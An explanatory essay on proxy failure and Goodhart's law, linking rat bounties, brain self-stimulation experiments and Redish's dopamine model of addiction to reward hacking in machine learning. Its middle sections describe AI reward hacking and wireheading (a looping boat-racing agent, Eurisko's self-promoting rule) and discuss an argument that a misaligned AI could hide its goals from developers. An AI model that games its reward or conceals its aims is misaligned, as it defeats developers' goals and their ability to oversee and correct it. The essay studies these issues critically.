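# When a reward stands in for a good that is hard to observe: proxy failure and the addiction analogy

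## Proxies, goals and what it means for a proxy to fail

Proxy failure occurs when someone rewards a measurable signal in place of a good that is hard to observe, and the reward itself makes the signal a less reliable measure of that good. For example, when a school system pays for high test scores, teachers aim their lessons at the test. Economists, biologists and AI researchers have each described this pattern, mostly under different names. Drug addiction has become a popular illustration because a drug triggers a brain signal that normally accompanies something useful, without supplying anything useful.

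*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) gives a general account of these cases. It begins with a plague scare in Hanoi, where French colonial officials started paying rat catchers for every dead rat in the spring of 1902. Over the following months the number of corpses rose exponentially, but the population in the sewers seemed no smaller. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying for tails and opened the scheme to the whole city at one cent a tail. Residents brought in thousands. Then people began to notice live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the city ended the programme, the farmers released their now worthless stock and the rat population surged.

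The Hanoi case illustrates the account's four terms. The *goal* is the outcome somebody wants, here fewer rats. The *proxy* is the output rewarded in place of the goal, at first rat corpses and then tails. The *regulator* is the part of the system that gives feedback based on the proxy, here the colonial government. The *agents* are whatever the feedback acts on, here the residents. John and colleagues use all four terms very broadly. A market or a peahen choosing a mate can be a regulator, and a company, a peacock or a candidate strategy inside a computer program can be an agent. An agent doesn't need awareness, but it does need more than one way of producing the proxy. Similarly, saying that a peahen has a "goal" means only that she behaves as if she were trying to have fit offspring, whether or not her brain represents that aim.

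A proxy fails only relative to somebody's goal. The bounty worked well for the rat farmers. In a company, management may want profit but reward the sales department for revenue. The department then takes revenue as its own goal and rewards its staff for the number of calls they make. Staff who keep calls short to fit more in meet their own targets but work against the goals of the department and the company. Sometimes people welcome the divergence between proxy and goal. The sweetener aspartame binds to the tongue's sweetness receptors without delivering the calories that sweetness used to indicate. People buy it for that reason, even though it defeats the receptors' evolutionary function.

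### Why regulators use proxies, and when the pressure starts

John and colleagues give three reasons why a regulator can rarely reward the goal directly. First, it often cannot observe the goal. Hanoi could not run a continuous rat census, and even with one it would not have known whom to pay, since a smaller population is the joint result of everyone's efforts and each resident could have left the catching to the neighbours. Second, no regulator can foresee everything that agents might do. A proxy that held up in all circumstances would need a model of every possible action and all its consequences. Third, a regulator has to rank its options. If it ranks them consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, it behaves as though it had given each option a single score. That score may condense a great deal of information, but many goals cannot be reduced to one number.

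Braganza (2022), one of the four authors, had earlier made a similar argument about societies that rely on competition. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* stresses deadlines and budgets. For example, a journal has to accept or reject a study before anyone can know whether the result will replicate, and an exam can contain only a limited number of questions.

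According to John and colleagues, using a proxy creates pressure towards failure only if two conditions hold. First, feedback that depends on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and higher stakes make the pressure stronger. Second, the system must be complex enough that some causes of the proxy are at least partly independent of the goal.

A diagram in their paper sorts the causes into three kinds, which Hanoi's rat bounty can illustrate. Sealing a sewer would have served only the goal, by reducing the number of rats without producing any tails. Killing wild rats and handing in their tails served both the goal and the proxy. Cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat run raised only the proxy. The city offered the bounty to encourage killing, but such a bounty tends to shift effort towards tail-cutting, possibly at the expense of sealing sewers, because it pays the same for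 a tail from a live rat as for one from a dead rat. The paper points out that the diagram understates the harm in Hanoi. Farming rats added rats as well as diverting effort from the goal, so an accurate diagram needs another arrow to show that producing the proxy damaged the goal.

Effort drifts towards actions that raise only the proxy mostly because they are often easier. This can happen without anyone intending it. Braganza describes a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which research groups compete on how much they publish and successful groups pass on their methods. No group in the model changes its methods in response to incentives, but careless methods still take over because groups that use them publish more and so leave more successors. The result depends on the assumption that there are always practices that raise output by giving up rigour, which is the second condition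 again. John and colleagues suggest that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that raising the proxy also serves the goal. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs a rigorous test.

### How badly a proxy can fail

John and colleagues model the word "failure" on "market failure", in which a market may still partly work. Their cases range from a slight loss of accuracy to a disaster.

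In the mildest cases, a proxy only becomes noisier. A regulator may tolerate this, which is sensible if the mistakes do too little harm to justify gathering better information. In proxy inflation, agents find ways to produce more of the proxy, and the regulator responds by demanding more. This need not destroy information. If every student's mark rises by ten points, the order of the students is unchanged, and an employer who knows about the rise has lost nothing. But inflation can be hard to reverse. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the policy.

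In more serious failures, pursuing the proxy stops helping the goal. The Lincoln Electric company once paid its typists by the keystroke, and the typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key repeatedly. A keystroke count inflated this way doesn't show how much useful typing has been done. In the worst cases, pursuing the proxy does harm, as in Hanoi and at the American bank Wells Fargo, where sales incentives led staff to open accounts for customers without their knowledge and against their interest.

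A weakening correlation alone is therefore poor evidence of harm. To tell a noisy proxy from a harmful one, someone has to measure the goal another way, for example by counting live rats.

Several things can limit the pressure. The proxy may have such a direct causal link to the goal that agents cannot fake it, as biologists suppose for some animal signals. The regulator may itself be under selection. A firm whose bonus scheme rewards the wrong thing loses money and may go bankrupt, which gives managers a reason to fix the scheme. Public institutions may not face such selection, and John and colleagues expect their proxy failures to last longer and reach further. Regulators can also weaken the incentive. A recurring result in economic models of pay is that the easier a performance measure is to distort, the less an employer should pay for it, which helps to explain why so many firms pay fixed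 wages.

### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

Proxy failure is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He was writing about a government that hoped to steer the economy through a financial quantity, and banks and traders who changed their behaviour once it tried.

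Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audit in British universities that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into their target. Her version is more memorable than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since he described only a tendency. His version is also about a relation between two quantities, which a policymaker might exploit without announcing any target, while hers is about people who know what is being counted. John and colleagues quote Strathern, but their account is closer to Goodhart's because it describes a pressure that other forces may offset. Later writers have divided the law into four variants according to how the link between proxy and goal breaks down.

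### Reward as a proxy in machine learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. At each step the program, or learner, takes an action in some situation and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, which in general gives a probability for each action in each situation. *Training* adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Over many rounds this raises the expected total, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. Nothing in the procedure refers to what the developers intended when they chose the rewards. In the terms used above, the developer is the regulator, the reward is the proxy and the policy is the agent.

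A developer can write down the reward for a board game, such as one for a win and zero for a loss. No such formula exists for tasks like answering questions helpfully, and asking a person to score every attempt would take far too long. Developers therefore often collect a limited number of human judgements, typically choices between two answers to the same question, and train a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model scores the learner's answers, and the learner trains on those scores. The reward model is a proxy for human approval, which is itself an imperfect proxy for helpfulness because people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

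*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that does not serve the goal the reward was meant to track. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for each gram of dirt it picks up, and it learns to tip out its bin and vacuum the same dirt again. The dirt is weighed correctly each time, but the floor gets no cleaner. *Wireheading* means acting directly on the reward signal or its source. The robot would be wireheading if it altered the memory cell that stores its reward. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. In Hanoi, farming rats was reward hacking, and a clerk who wrote invented tails into the ledger would have been wireheading. The broad definition of reward hacking also covers most wireheading. The distinction is still useful because a better choice of what to reward might stop the robot from emptying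 its bin but would not protect the memory cell. Some cases fall between the two, such as a robot that covers its camera so that it registers no dirt.

### Whether this is one phenomenon

John and colleagues claim that rat bounties, inflated grades, showy plumage, badly trained programs and drug addiction resemble one another and also share a mechanism. In addiction, they treat bursts of the brain chemical dopamine as the proxy. They concede that the existing formal models belong to separate fields, that nobody knows how those models relate to one another, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like. Some of the twenty commentaries published with the article challenge it on this point.

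Jonathan Bartlett objects to the mechanism the article proposes, because it treats the selection of actions and the selection of traits as equivalent and he regards them as opposites. A person can choose a step now because of what it will lead to later, as a Hanoi rat farmer could feed animals for weeks to collect the bounty. Natural selection does not favor traits for their future usefulness, so a trait that is useless today gains no advantage from being a step toward a useful one.

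The article's defence, in an appendix, draws on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea that consequences determine which behaviours persist, much as they determine which traits do. Either way, whatever yields more of the proxy becomes more common. This is enough to support the claim that a pressure exists in both kinds of system, but little more. Bartlett's distinction matters for which shortcuts an agent can reach, because an agent with foresight can use routes that bring a loss at first and a larger gain later, which a blind process will mostly miss. So a case from evolution is weak evidence about how a planner will behave. Reinforcement learning can involve both blind selection and planning, since training selects on reward already received, while the resulting policy may be able to plan.

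The psychologist Bruce Burns doubts that proxies are always at fault. Mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, also replace a hard question with an easy one, yet they do not seem to get worse with use. He attributes this to a person's memory having no aims that conflict with the person's judgement. If the residents of Hanoi had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did, tails might have been an adequate proxy. This argument is persuasive for human agents, and it suggests bringing their goals closer to the regulator's and worrying less about finding a better measure. It applies less well to the research groups in Smaldino and McElreath's model, where careless methods spread without anyone wanting them to.

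Jakob Kapeller and three fellow social scientists object more narrowly that many bad proxies were bad from the start. Academic publishers earn profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent, helped by indirect subsidies, monopoly rights and the unpaid work of researchers. Profit is a poor measure of what such firms contribute, even without a feedback loop to distort it. The theory survives this objection but applies to fewer cases. A case for proxy failure has to show both that the proxy diverges from the goal and that optimising the proxy widened the gap.

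José-Miguel Fernández-Dols blames proxy failure on goals. He argues that ideals such as liberty or sanctity have no single correct measure, and that institutions can survive for centuries with measures that plainly fail to capture them. He interprets the Hanoi case the same way. The French had built sewers that were a perfect home for rats, as part of an impossible project of recreating France in the tropics, and tail-cutting let everyone get by. This may well be right as history, but reducing the number of rats was a definite aim, however foolish the larger project, and the bounty worked against it. The objection has more force when nobody can say what would count as reaching the goal, because "divergence" then has no clear meaning. Braganza had anticipated this difficulty for whole societies. He grants that their goals are extremely hard to define but posits one anyway, because people who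 decline to name a goal cannot notice when a proxy has diverged from it.

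## How addiction became a model of proxy failure

The comparison between addiction and badly chosen rewards goes back to experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds began implanting electrodes in rats at McGill University, intending to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. One electrode missed its target, and the rat kept returning to the spot where Olds had last switched on the current. Olds followed this up with Peter Milner, a graduate student who had taught him to implant electrodes. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would press a lever repeatedly for only a brief pulse of current.

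*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes Olds's own description of the early tests. The first rat to get a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenters cut the current after thirty minutes, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. In another test, Olds kept a rat without food for 24 hours and then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. The rat received current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there and always stopped at that point without going on to the food.

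*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gave evidence that rats sought the current, and that it did not merely set off a compulsive movement in an animal shut in a small box. Rats running a maze to reach a pedal that delivered current learned the route almost as fast as rats running for food. Their first run of each day is the most informative, because they had not yet received any current that day. That run averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. In a further test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get more current. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to reach it than rats deprived of food for 24 hours tolerated to reach food.

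### Whether the rats starved

Popular versions of the story often end with the rats pressing the lever until they starve. Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan write in *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021) that no rats died in the original experiments, although a rumour soon spread that they regularly starved this way. Later experiments gave the rumour some support.

How much the rats pressed depended heavily on the electrode's position. Olds found that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and thirst, kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed considerably when they had access all day, as if they had had enough.

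Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested sixteen rats that could get water only in daily half-hour sessions. One lever delivered water and another delivered electric current to the brain. Over four days, eight of the rats almost completely neglected the water. When the researchers repeated the test with hungry rats and food pellets, the same eight neglected the food, while the other eight kept eating. Seven of the self-depriving rats, and none of the others, had electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus.

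Some researchers had suspected that rats neglected food because the current switched off their hunger. Rossi and Stutz tested this by recording when each rat stimulated itself, then replaying the same pattern of current while only the food or water lever worked. The rats did not eat or drink less, so they seem to have preferred the current to food while still hungry.

This preference is not always fatal. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat unlimited access to the current for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. To survive that long, it must have eaten and drunk. This was only one animal, but the result suggests that the short sessions in the other experiments contributed to the starvation by forcing the rats to choose between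 food and current.

### From rats to AI systems

In the 1960s the American researcher Robert Heath let patients with implanted electrodes stimulate their own brains, and they reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming urge to repeat the stimulation. According to Sandberg and Moynihan, the word "wirehead" first appeared in a 1969 story by the science fiction writer Larry Niven. Writers on AI later adopted the term.

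Yampolskiy (2014) opens *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* with Olds and Milner's rats. He claims the rats lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and died early, which goes well beyond what happened in 1954. He calls drug use a classic human example of wireheading. Following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, he extends the idea to counterfeit money, cheating in exams and sex with contraception. In each case, he argues, people get a reward without the productive behaviour it was meant to encourage.

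Yampolskiy's machine examples both come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules, and it rated each rule by how often the rule contributed to a good result. One rule earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. This is much more like the clerk who writes invented rat tails into the ledger than a person craving a drug, and Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure.

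Sandberg and Moynihan compare the stereotype of a drug addict with a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program steered in circles to collect points and never finished the race. They call this wireheading and treat the word as a synonym for reward hacking. By the definitions used here, it was only reward hacking, because the boat hit the targets and the game counted them correctly. Using one word for both makes the analogy look stronger than it is, because a poorly chosen score and an electrode in the brain then appear to be the same problem.

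### The argument in five premises

The analogy can be written out as an argument:

1. The designer could not reward the good itself, and so rewarded a signal that usually went with it.
2. The learner comes to do what raises the signal.
3. New means appear that raise the signal without the good.
4. These means are cheaper or stronger than the ordinary ones.
5. So the learner gives up the good for the signal.

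"Designer" here includes evolution, which designs nothing on purpose. Each line needs its own evidence.

An AI developer chooses the reward, so it is easy to show that the reward is a stand-in. To show the same for brain stimulation, researchers have to show that the system the current activates normally responds to useful things. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) offers some evidence that it does. Every rat that ate when the current came on also worked hard to get the current, and hunger often made the rats press faster. Olds later used finer electrodes and found places where rats would stimulate themselves even though the current did not make them eat or drink. This finding fits a general signal for many kinds of good better than a signal for food alone.

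An experimenter can test whether a learner does what raises the signal by changing the signal and seeing whether behaviour follows. The first rat with a lever passed this test when it stopped pressing soon after the current was turned off. However, an animal can work for a signal without wanting as much of it as possible. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same pulse, but one also slightly raised the strength of the current and the other lowered it. The rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. They may have wanted only a moderate amount, or a strong current may have had unpleasant effects, since Olds had found that a stronger current can spread to neighbouring areas where stimulation works as a punishment.

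To show that something raises the signal without the good, researchers must measure both. The electrode is a clear case because the stimulation provides no food. For drugs, researchers often measure the weakest current that a rat will work for. The review *Fischer 344 and Lewis Rat Strains as a Model of Genetic Vulnerability* reports that drugs of abuse lower this threshold. This links drugs to the circuits that Olds stimulated, but it doesn't show whether a drug benefits its user.

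A reward can be stronger than another without being easier to get. In Rossi and Stutz's experiment, food and current each took one press of a lever, so the self-depriving rats were not saving effort. But these rats had pressed fastest for current before any food or water was available, which suggests that current was a stronger reward for them than for the others. Strength probably matters more than ease for heroin too, since users spend money and time to get it and risk arrest.

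The last line doesn't strictly follow from the other four. A learner may tire of the signal, as Olds's rats with forward electrodes seemed to, or it may pursue the signal for most of the day and still eat, as Valenstein and Beer's rat must have done. Researchers therefore have to observe directly whether the learner gives up the good, and vary the alternatives to see whether its choice changes.

### Three versions of the analogy

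Writers who compare proxy failure to addiction do not always have the same parties in mind. At least three versions are in use.

| Version | Regulator | Agent | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and the organism | Natural selection, through the reward system it produced | The organism | Pleasures such as sweetness and sex | Passing on genes |
| The brain's valuation system | The circuit that ranks possible behaviours | Competing representations of actions and things | Dopamine signals and the strength of connections between neurons | The organism's fitness or wellbeing |
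| The developer and the AI system | The developer, through training | The policy | The reward | What the developer wanted the system to do |

In the evolutionary version, natural selection acts on reproduction over many generations, but the brains it has produced learn within one lifetime from rewards such as sweetness. A person can therefore spend a lifetime pursuing those rewards at the expense of reproduction, and selection corrects this only in later generations, if at all.

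John and colleagues apply the idea of proxy failure to the brain, which has to divide limited attention, time and energy among possible actions. In their account, it relies on a rough estimate of value, which dopamine helps to convey. An unexpected reward triggers a burst of dopamine, which helps to strengthen the connections behind the plans and perceptions that led to the reward. Over time, the strength of these connections comes to stand for how valuable an activity has been on average, and activities with stronger connections tend to outcompete others for attention and time.

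Many addictive drugs interfere with dopamine directly. The neural connections behind drug use grow stronger whether or not the drug has done the person any good, so drug-seeking displaces other behavior more often. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine. The person then needs larger doses, and other activities come to seem less worthwhile.

Only the extra credit given to drug use is proxy failure in the ordinary sense. The loss of sensitivity also changes the regulator, because a meal or a friendship that is as good as before now earns less credit. John and colleagues also point out that most people restrain such impulses from day to day, and laws and social surroundings affect who becomes addicted. They say that only their description of addiction as proxy failure is new, since the neuroscience was already established. David Redish had put a related idea about drugs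 and dopamine into equations in 2004.

A conclusion drawn from one version may not hold in another, because the person with the addiction has a different role in each. In the evolutionary version, the person is the agent. In the brain version, the person contains both the regulator and the agents, and also suffers the damage. An AI system, by contrast, is separate from its developer. If the developer keeps the reward formula fixed, a training run also has no obvious counterpart to the brain's falling sensitivity.

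### Fitness or wellbeing

A proxy fails only relative to a goal, so the same behaviour can be a failure by one standard and a success by another. Contraception lets people have the pleasure of sex without conceiving. This is a failure if the goal is reproductive fitness (success in passing on genes), but often a success if the goal is wellbeing, because people can choose whether and when to have children. Heroin can work against both goals, since it can kill young people and ruin the health and relationships of those who survive. Morphine, a closely related drug, can serve wellbeing by relieving pain after an operation, with little effect on how many children the patient has.

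We cannot sort these cases by looking at the brain's signal alone. John and colleagues maintain that their account works whether the goal is fitness, utility or wellbeing. This is reasonable as a claim about the mechanism, but whether a case counts as a failure still depends on the goal. Their summary table lists learning as the goal for addiction. By that standard, a drug causes a failure as soon as the brain learns a false value from it, even in someone who uses it twice and comes to no harm.

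John and colleagues set one condition, that a person's choices must not automatically count as good for that person. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who modelled addiction as rational choice, took drug use to reflect the user's preferences. If people by definition want what they choose, the brain's proxy cannot fail.

In the AI version, the goal belongs to the developer, so contraception is in one respect a closer parallel than heroin. People who use contraception may be doing well by their own standards while defeating the "goal" of evolution. An AI system could likewise defeat its developer's goal without showing any damage or distress. Someone who expects a failing AI system to resemble a person ruined by heroin may overlook one that works smoothly towards the wrong goal.

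### When someone else profits from the gap

David Manheim, co-author of a paper on the variants of Goodhart's law, distinguishes addiction from exploitation by how people got hooked rather than how they behave afterwards. Someone who decides to try heroin and cannot stop is addicted. A dealer who gives a naive teenager a free sample to gain a customer is exploiting the teenager. Manheim's other examples of exploitation include snack foods engineered to make people eat more and video games that sell random prizes in "loot boxes". He thinks modern life has become more addictive mainly because companies have become better at exploiting people on a large scale.

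His reason is that a company can apply more optimisation pressure than a person can. A person alone finds only a limited number of ways to trigger pleasure without benefit, and may notice the problem and stop. A company can test many recipes or game designs on many customers and keep whichever sells best. It gains from the gap between what customers crave and what is good for them, so it has a reason to widen that gap.

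The line between the two is less sharp than Manheim's examples suggest. An adult who chooses to try heroin usually buys it from someone who profits, and many products that people crave are also good for them in moderation. It may be more useful to ask how much of the harm comes from somebody's deliberate search for what people cannot resist. The answer affects the remedy, since advice about self-control does little to change a seller's incentives. The rat experiments are limited as a model here because Olds, who placed the electrodes, earned nothing when the rats pressed the lever.

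### Drug users as a model of deceptive AI

In a 2021 post on an AI safety forum, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also use the analogy to make an argument about deception, comparing people with severe addictions to AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Nadia Mir-Montazeri, a doctor who had worked on a psychiatric ward, describes a young heroin user whose details she combined from several patients. He repeatedly persuades his family that he has changed, stays for a few days, and leaves with their money.

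Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner attribute his lying to his situation. He needs money and shelter from people who want him to stop using drugs, and they will help only if they believe he wants to stop too. So he has a reason to pretend to share their aims until he gets what he needs. An AI system whose goals differed from its developers' could have a similar reason to hide the difference.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also link addiction to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to seek many of the same means, such as money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five such means, and they find three of them in people with addictions: acquiring resources, improving their techniques, and protecting their goals from change. The evidence for the last is weak. They concede that people probably don't protect their addiction on purpose, and they attribute the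 effect largely to the people drug users spend time with.

The post is more convincing about incentives than about addiction. None of the five premises above mentions deception. A teenager who hides a relationship from strict parents has the same kind of reason to lie, even though no reward signal has been corrupted. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner accept that such behaviour is common throughout human life, but argue that addiction makes it easier to study because people with addictions are so single-minded.

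Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's own account of treatment is evidence against this single-mindedness. In motivational interviewing, a therapist asks patients to identify their most important values, such as love or honesty, and consider how drug use fits with them. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also regard the patient's own wish to stop as essential to recovery. An agent that wanted only the drug would have no such values and no wish to stop. A psychiatric ward is also a poor place to judge how typical such behaviour is, because people who stop without treatment never arrive there.

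Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner recognise other limits to the analogy. Heavy drug use tends to impair thinking, which restricts the harm a user can do, and they see no reason to expect the same restriction in AI systems. They also warn that people can easily imagine what a drug user is thinking because drug users are human, which could mislead anyone trying to predict what an AI system will do.

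## How a drug could corrupt the brain's learning signal

Someone who overrates a drug at first should learn from experience and lower the estimate, so a false dopamine signal alone doesn't explain why people keep taking the drug. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed that drugs also prevent this correction. His model makes precise the popular idea that drugs "hijack" the brain's reward system, and other researchers have since tested several of its predictions.

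### Learning from prediction errors

The model builds on a theory in which a brain learns by comparing the reward it expected with the reward it got. Suppose a monkey hears a tone shortly before it receives fruit juice. Let V be the reward the monkey expects once it hears the tone. V starts at 0, and the juice is worth 1. When the juice first arrives, the prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the monkey raises V by a fixed fraction of that error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, V becomes 0.1. The next error is 0.9, which raises V to 0.19, and after 22 pairings V is about 0.9. As V approaches 1, the error approaches 0 and learning slows to a stop.

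A more general formula also covers rewards that are several steps away. When a learner moves from one situation to the next, the prediction error δ is

δ = γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(now)

Here R is the reward the learner receives on arriving, V(next) is the reward it still expects from there, and V(now) is what it expected before it moved. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes delayed rewards count for less, and d is the length of the delay. The learner multiplies δ by the learning rate and adds the result to V(now). Because V(next) is part of the formula, a situation can gain value just by leading to another valuable one. Researchers call this method temporal-difference learning.

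Once the monkey has learned what the tone means, the formula gives a positive error when the tone sounds unexpectedly and no error when the juice follows. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is negative.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. As Keiflin and Janak (2015) explain in *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction*, these neurons respond to tasty food with a burst of activity, which is stronger when the food is unexpected. With training, the burst moves from the reward to the cue that comes before it. When an expected reward doesn't arrive, the neurons fire less than usual. Many neuroscientists therefore think that dopamine bursts carry δ. As Redish acknowledged, the match is imperfect because the drop in firing after a missing reward is much smaller than the burst after an unexpected one.

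### An error that never reaches zero

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the dose. Redish represented this effect as a dopamine surge, D, and changed the formula to

δ = max{γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

where "max" means the larger of the two quantities in braces. After a dose, the error can never be smaller than D. A learner that expects too much from food gets a negative error and lowers its estimate. A learner that expects too much from the drug still gets a positive error, so it raises its estimate even further.

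In a simplified example that leaves out delays and anything that happens after the dose, let R = 1 and D = 0.025, the values in one of Redish's simulations, and let the learning rate be 0.1. The drug's learned value passes 1 after 36 doses. From then on the error is always D, so each dose raises the value by 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025. After about 436 doses in total, the drug's value passes that of an alternative worth 2, even though R is still 1. Without D, the drug's value would settle at 1.

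| Number of doses | Learned value without D | Learned value with D added and a minimum error of D | Learned value with D added but no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.162 | 1.025 |
| 436 | 1.000 | 2.002 | 1.025 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 3.412 | 1.025 |

The last column shows the result without the minimum. If the drug only added D to the ordinary error, the learner's expectation would rise to 1.025 and stop there. That would overrate the drug by 2.5 per cent, which hardly amounts to addiction. The runaway growth comes from the assumption that the learner's expectations can't cancel the surge.

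The model's learner chooses each option in proportion to its value, so it still sometimes chooses the alternative after the drug's value has passed it. Against an alternative worth 2, it would take the drug about a third of the time after 36 doses, half the time after 436, and 63 per cent of the time after 1,000. Redish used R to explain why people start taking a drug and D to explain why use gradually becomes compulsive. The shift to compulsive use does not require a change in the brain's sensitivity to dopamine.

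Redish thought it highly unlikely that any value in a real brain could grow without limit, so he also simulated a version in which each dose made all rewards, including the drug, 1 per cent less effective. The values then stayed finite, and the simulated behaviour was similar. With this change, D in the example above can add no more than 0.25 in total, so the drug's value never reaches 2. The drug can still overtake the alternative, mostly because the alternative's reward keeps shrinking, while the minimum error keeps the drug's learned value from falling when the learner takes a dose.

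### Predictions about price and dopamine

If a drug's value keeps growing, a fixed price should matter less and less. In the example, a price equivalent to 0.5 per dose is half of the drug's value after 36 doses but only a quarter after 436. Redish concluded that vouchers for staying off a drug should work best early in an addiction. He also cited evidence that price affects drug use, but less than it affects the use of natural rewards such as food. This evidence fits the model, but it would also fit a drug that users valued highly from the start. To test the model's more distinctive claim, researchers would have to track whether price affects the same users less as they gain experience.

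The model also predicts that experienced users should have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one caused by the cocaine itself. With food, the burst moves from the reward to the cue. Paul Phillips and colleagues had already found both bursts in rats that had learned to associate a sound and a light with cocaine. The cue and the drug each sharply raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives many of the dopamine neurons' fibres. However, *Disordered gambling* (Clark, 2014) describes the results of human tests as more equivocal.

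Even a clear double burst would be weak evidence for the model. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so almost any theory would predict a rise when the drug arrives. Experiments need to test whether the brain treats this rise as an error and keeps learning from it.

### Blocking

An effect called *blocking* provides such a test. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts food. An experimenter then presents the tone together with a light, again followed by food, and later tests the light alone. The rat barely responds to the light, although food has followed it many times. A rat that was not first trained on the tone alone does learn about the light. The theory of prediction errors explains the difference. The first rat already expected the food when it heard the tone, so there was no error and the light gained no value.

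If cocaine always produces an error of at least D, a light presented with a tone that already predicts the drug should still gain value. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine or other addictive drugs.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested Redish's prediction in rats that gave themselves cocaine. One group first took cocaine with a tone, while a control group took it without a signal. Both groups then took it with the tone and a light together. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, report that the light became associated with cocaine in the control group but not in the group that had already heard the tone. They concluded that the prediction was wrong.

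The result is stronger evidence against a large D than against a small one. With the numbers above, the light would gain only 0.0025 per dose in the blocking group, or 0.1 over forty doses. In the control group, where the tone and light share the credit, the light would reach about 0.5. An experiment could easily detect the difference between the groups and still miss the small gain in the blocking group.

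A defender of the model could therefore argue that D is small, but another result counts against a D of any size. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, cite an experiment in which animals pressed a lever less after receiving a smaller dose than they expected. This suggests that a drug can produce a negative error, which Redish's formula does not allow because even a dose smaller than expected must raise the drug's value.

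Nicotine may behave differently. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, reported no blocking in the subjects that responded most strongly to nicotine, and suggested that this could contribute to dependence. If they are right, the model may describe some individuals but not others. Dividing subjects into subgroups creates more chances of a false positive, though, and blocking can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too little training with the first cue. The result would be more convincing if other laboratories identified high-responders in advance and found the same pattern.

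Artificial dopamine can teach an animal, despite the result of the cocaine experiment. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons at the same moment the rats received a reward they already expected. The rats then learned about a redundant cue that they would otherwise have ignored. A brief burst of dopamine at the right moment can apparently act as a prediction error. Drugs may fail to have the same effect because they keep dopamine high for minutes, which is too long for the animal to identify any one cue as the cause.

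### Recordings from single dopamine neurons

In Redish's model, cues for a drug should come to trigger larger dopamine responses than cues for ordinary rewards. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by recording how the same neurons in rats responded to both kinds of cue. They used remifentanil, an opioid that wears off within minutes, so they could alternate drug and non-drug trials.

In the first experiment, thirsty rats heard one of three tones. One came before a drop of sugar water, another accompanied an infusion of remifentanil, and a third had no consequence. The rats could tell the tones apart, since they went to the sugar dispenser mostly when they heard the sugar tone. But the 21 dopamine neurons the researchers compared did not respond significantly differently to the sugar and drug tones. The neurons responded to all three tones for roughly the first fifth of a second, then kept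 responding to the sugar and drug tones at about the same rate for each.

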